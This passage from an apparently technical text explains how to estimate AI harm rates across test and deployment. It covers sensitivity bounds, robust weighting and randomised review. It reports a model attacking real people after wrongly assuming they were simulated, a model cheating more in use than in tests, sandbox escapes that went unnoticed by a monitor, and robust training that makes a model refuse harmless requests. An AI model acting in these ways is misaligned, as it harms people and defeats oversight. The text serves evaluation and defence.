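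The effect can also make a model behave worse in tests. During an AISI security evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An evaluator who assumes that models always behave better when tested, and so corrects every estimate of bad behaviour upwards, could make the estimate less accurate.

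### Allowing the ratio to be wrong

When the ratio cannot be trusted, the developer can calculate how wrong it would have to be to change the decision. A sensitivity bound assumes that the true weight of each record lies between w/Γ and Γw, for some stated factor Γ of at least 1. The highest possible harm rate comes from raising the weights of harmful records as far as this allows and lowering those of harmless records until the total is 1 again. For a self-normalised estimate p, ignoring sampling error, the range is

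from max(p/Γ, 1 − Γ(1 − p)) to min(Γp, 1 − (1 − p)/Γ).

With p = 0.12 and Γ = 2, the harm rate lies between 0.06 and 0.24. A developer who can tolerate a rate of 0.25 can report that the conclusion holds for Γ up to about 2.1.

The error can differ between harmful and harmless records, so the same bound also covers a change in behaviour. If the weighted test result is 0.06 and the true rate is 0.12, a Γ of 2 is just enough to cover the difference. For Fable 5.2, covering the difference between cheating rates of 7% and 34% would require a Γ of about 4.9.

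The developer cannot determine Γ from the data. Past comparisons between test results and real use are the best guide, but they may not apply to a new model. Γ also cannot correct for outcomes that are missing from the test altogether. If the test found no harm, the upper limit is zero for every Γ. In the restricted pilot, the self-normalised estimate was 0.025, and doubling it gives 0.05, still far below 0.12. The developer therefore needs a separate allowance for the uncovered share.

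An agent's importance weight multiplies the ratios from every step, so errors in them can compound. If each step's ratio may be wrong by 10%, the weight of a 50-step run may be wrong by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. Chen and colleagues list bounds for whole sequences as an open problem.

### Planning for the worst mix

Distributionally robust weighting replaces a single target distribution with a set of plausible ones and uses the worst result among them. One common set contains every distribution P′ with χ²(P′‖P) of at most ρ. If h is the harm rate for each kind of request, the worst average harm is

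E_P[h] + √(ρ · Var_P(h)),

provided that ρ is small enough for no share to become negative. In the post-release mix, h has an average of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.19. With ρ = 0.25, the worst case is about 0.22, which corresponds to a mix in which 40% of requests are hazardous instead of 20%. The result has the same form as pessimistic selection, an estimate with a penalty for spread. But the pessimistic penalty shrinks as the log grows, and this one does not, because more old data cannot reveal what future users will ask.

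Training with the method can make a model too cautious for the traffic it receives. For example, a model trained for a mix with 40% hazardous requests may refuse many harmless ones. The method also gives the most weight to records with the worst outcomes, including any that someone has mislabelled, so protecting against a changing mix can increase the damage from tampering. Like a sensitivity bound, it does not cover kinds of request missing from the log.

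### Review that nobody can predict

Reviewing real conversations avoids the gap between tests and deployment, but the selection must not depend entirely on something that users or the model can influence. If reviewers read only what a monitor flags, harm that the monitor misses has no chance of being reviewed, and weighting the reviewed conversations cannot correct for the omission.

AISI's results show that such misses can be common. AISI asked models to try to escape its most weakly protected simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of episodes, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all episodes. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards switched off.

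Developers can fix this by giving every conversation at least a small chance ε of review, whatever its score, and choosing at random which ones to review after they have ended. Neither the user nor the model can then know which conversations reviewers will read. The developer sets the review probabilities, so the inverse-probability weights are known exactly and cannot exceed 1/ε. As long as reviewers recognise the harm, the estimated number of harmful conversations is right on average even if users or the model adapt to the review policy. A model that behaves well because any conversation might be reviewed doesn't bias the estimate, because it also behaves that way in use.

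Randomising review has much smaller drawbacks than randomising a model's actions. Jeunen and colleagues need a logging policy that sometimes makes choices expected to be worse, and users get the worse results. Random review requires only reviewers' time and some loss of user privacy, but it is slow to find rare harm. If each harmful conversation has the minimum 0.1% chance of being reviewed, about 3,000 must take place before reviewers have a 95% chance of having read at least one.
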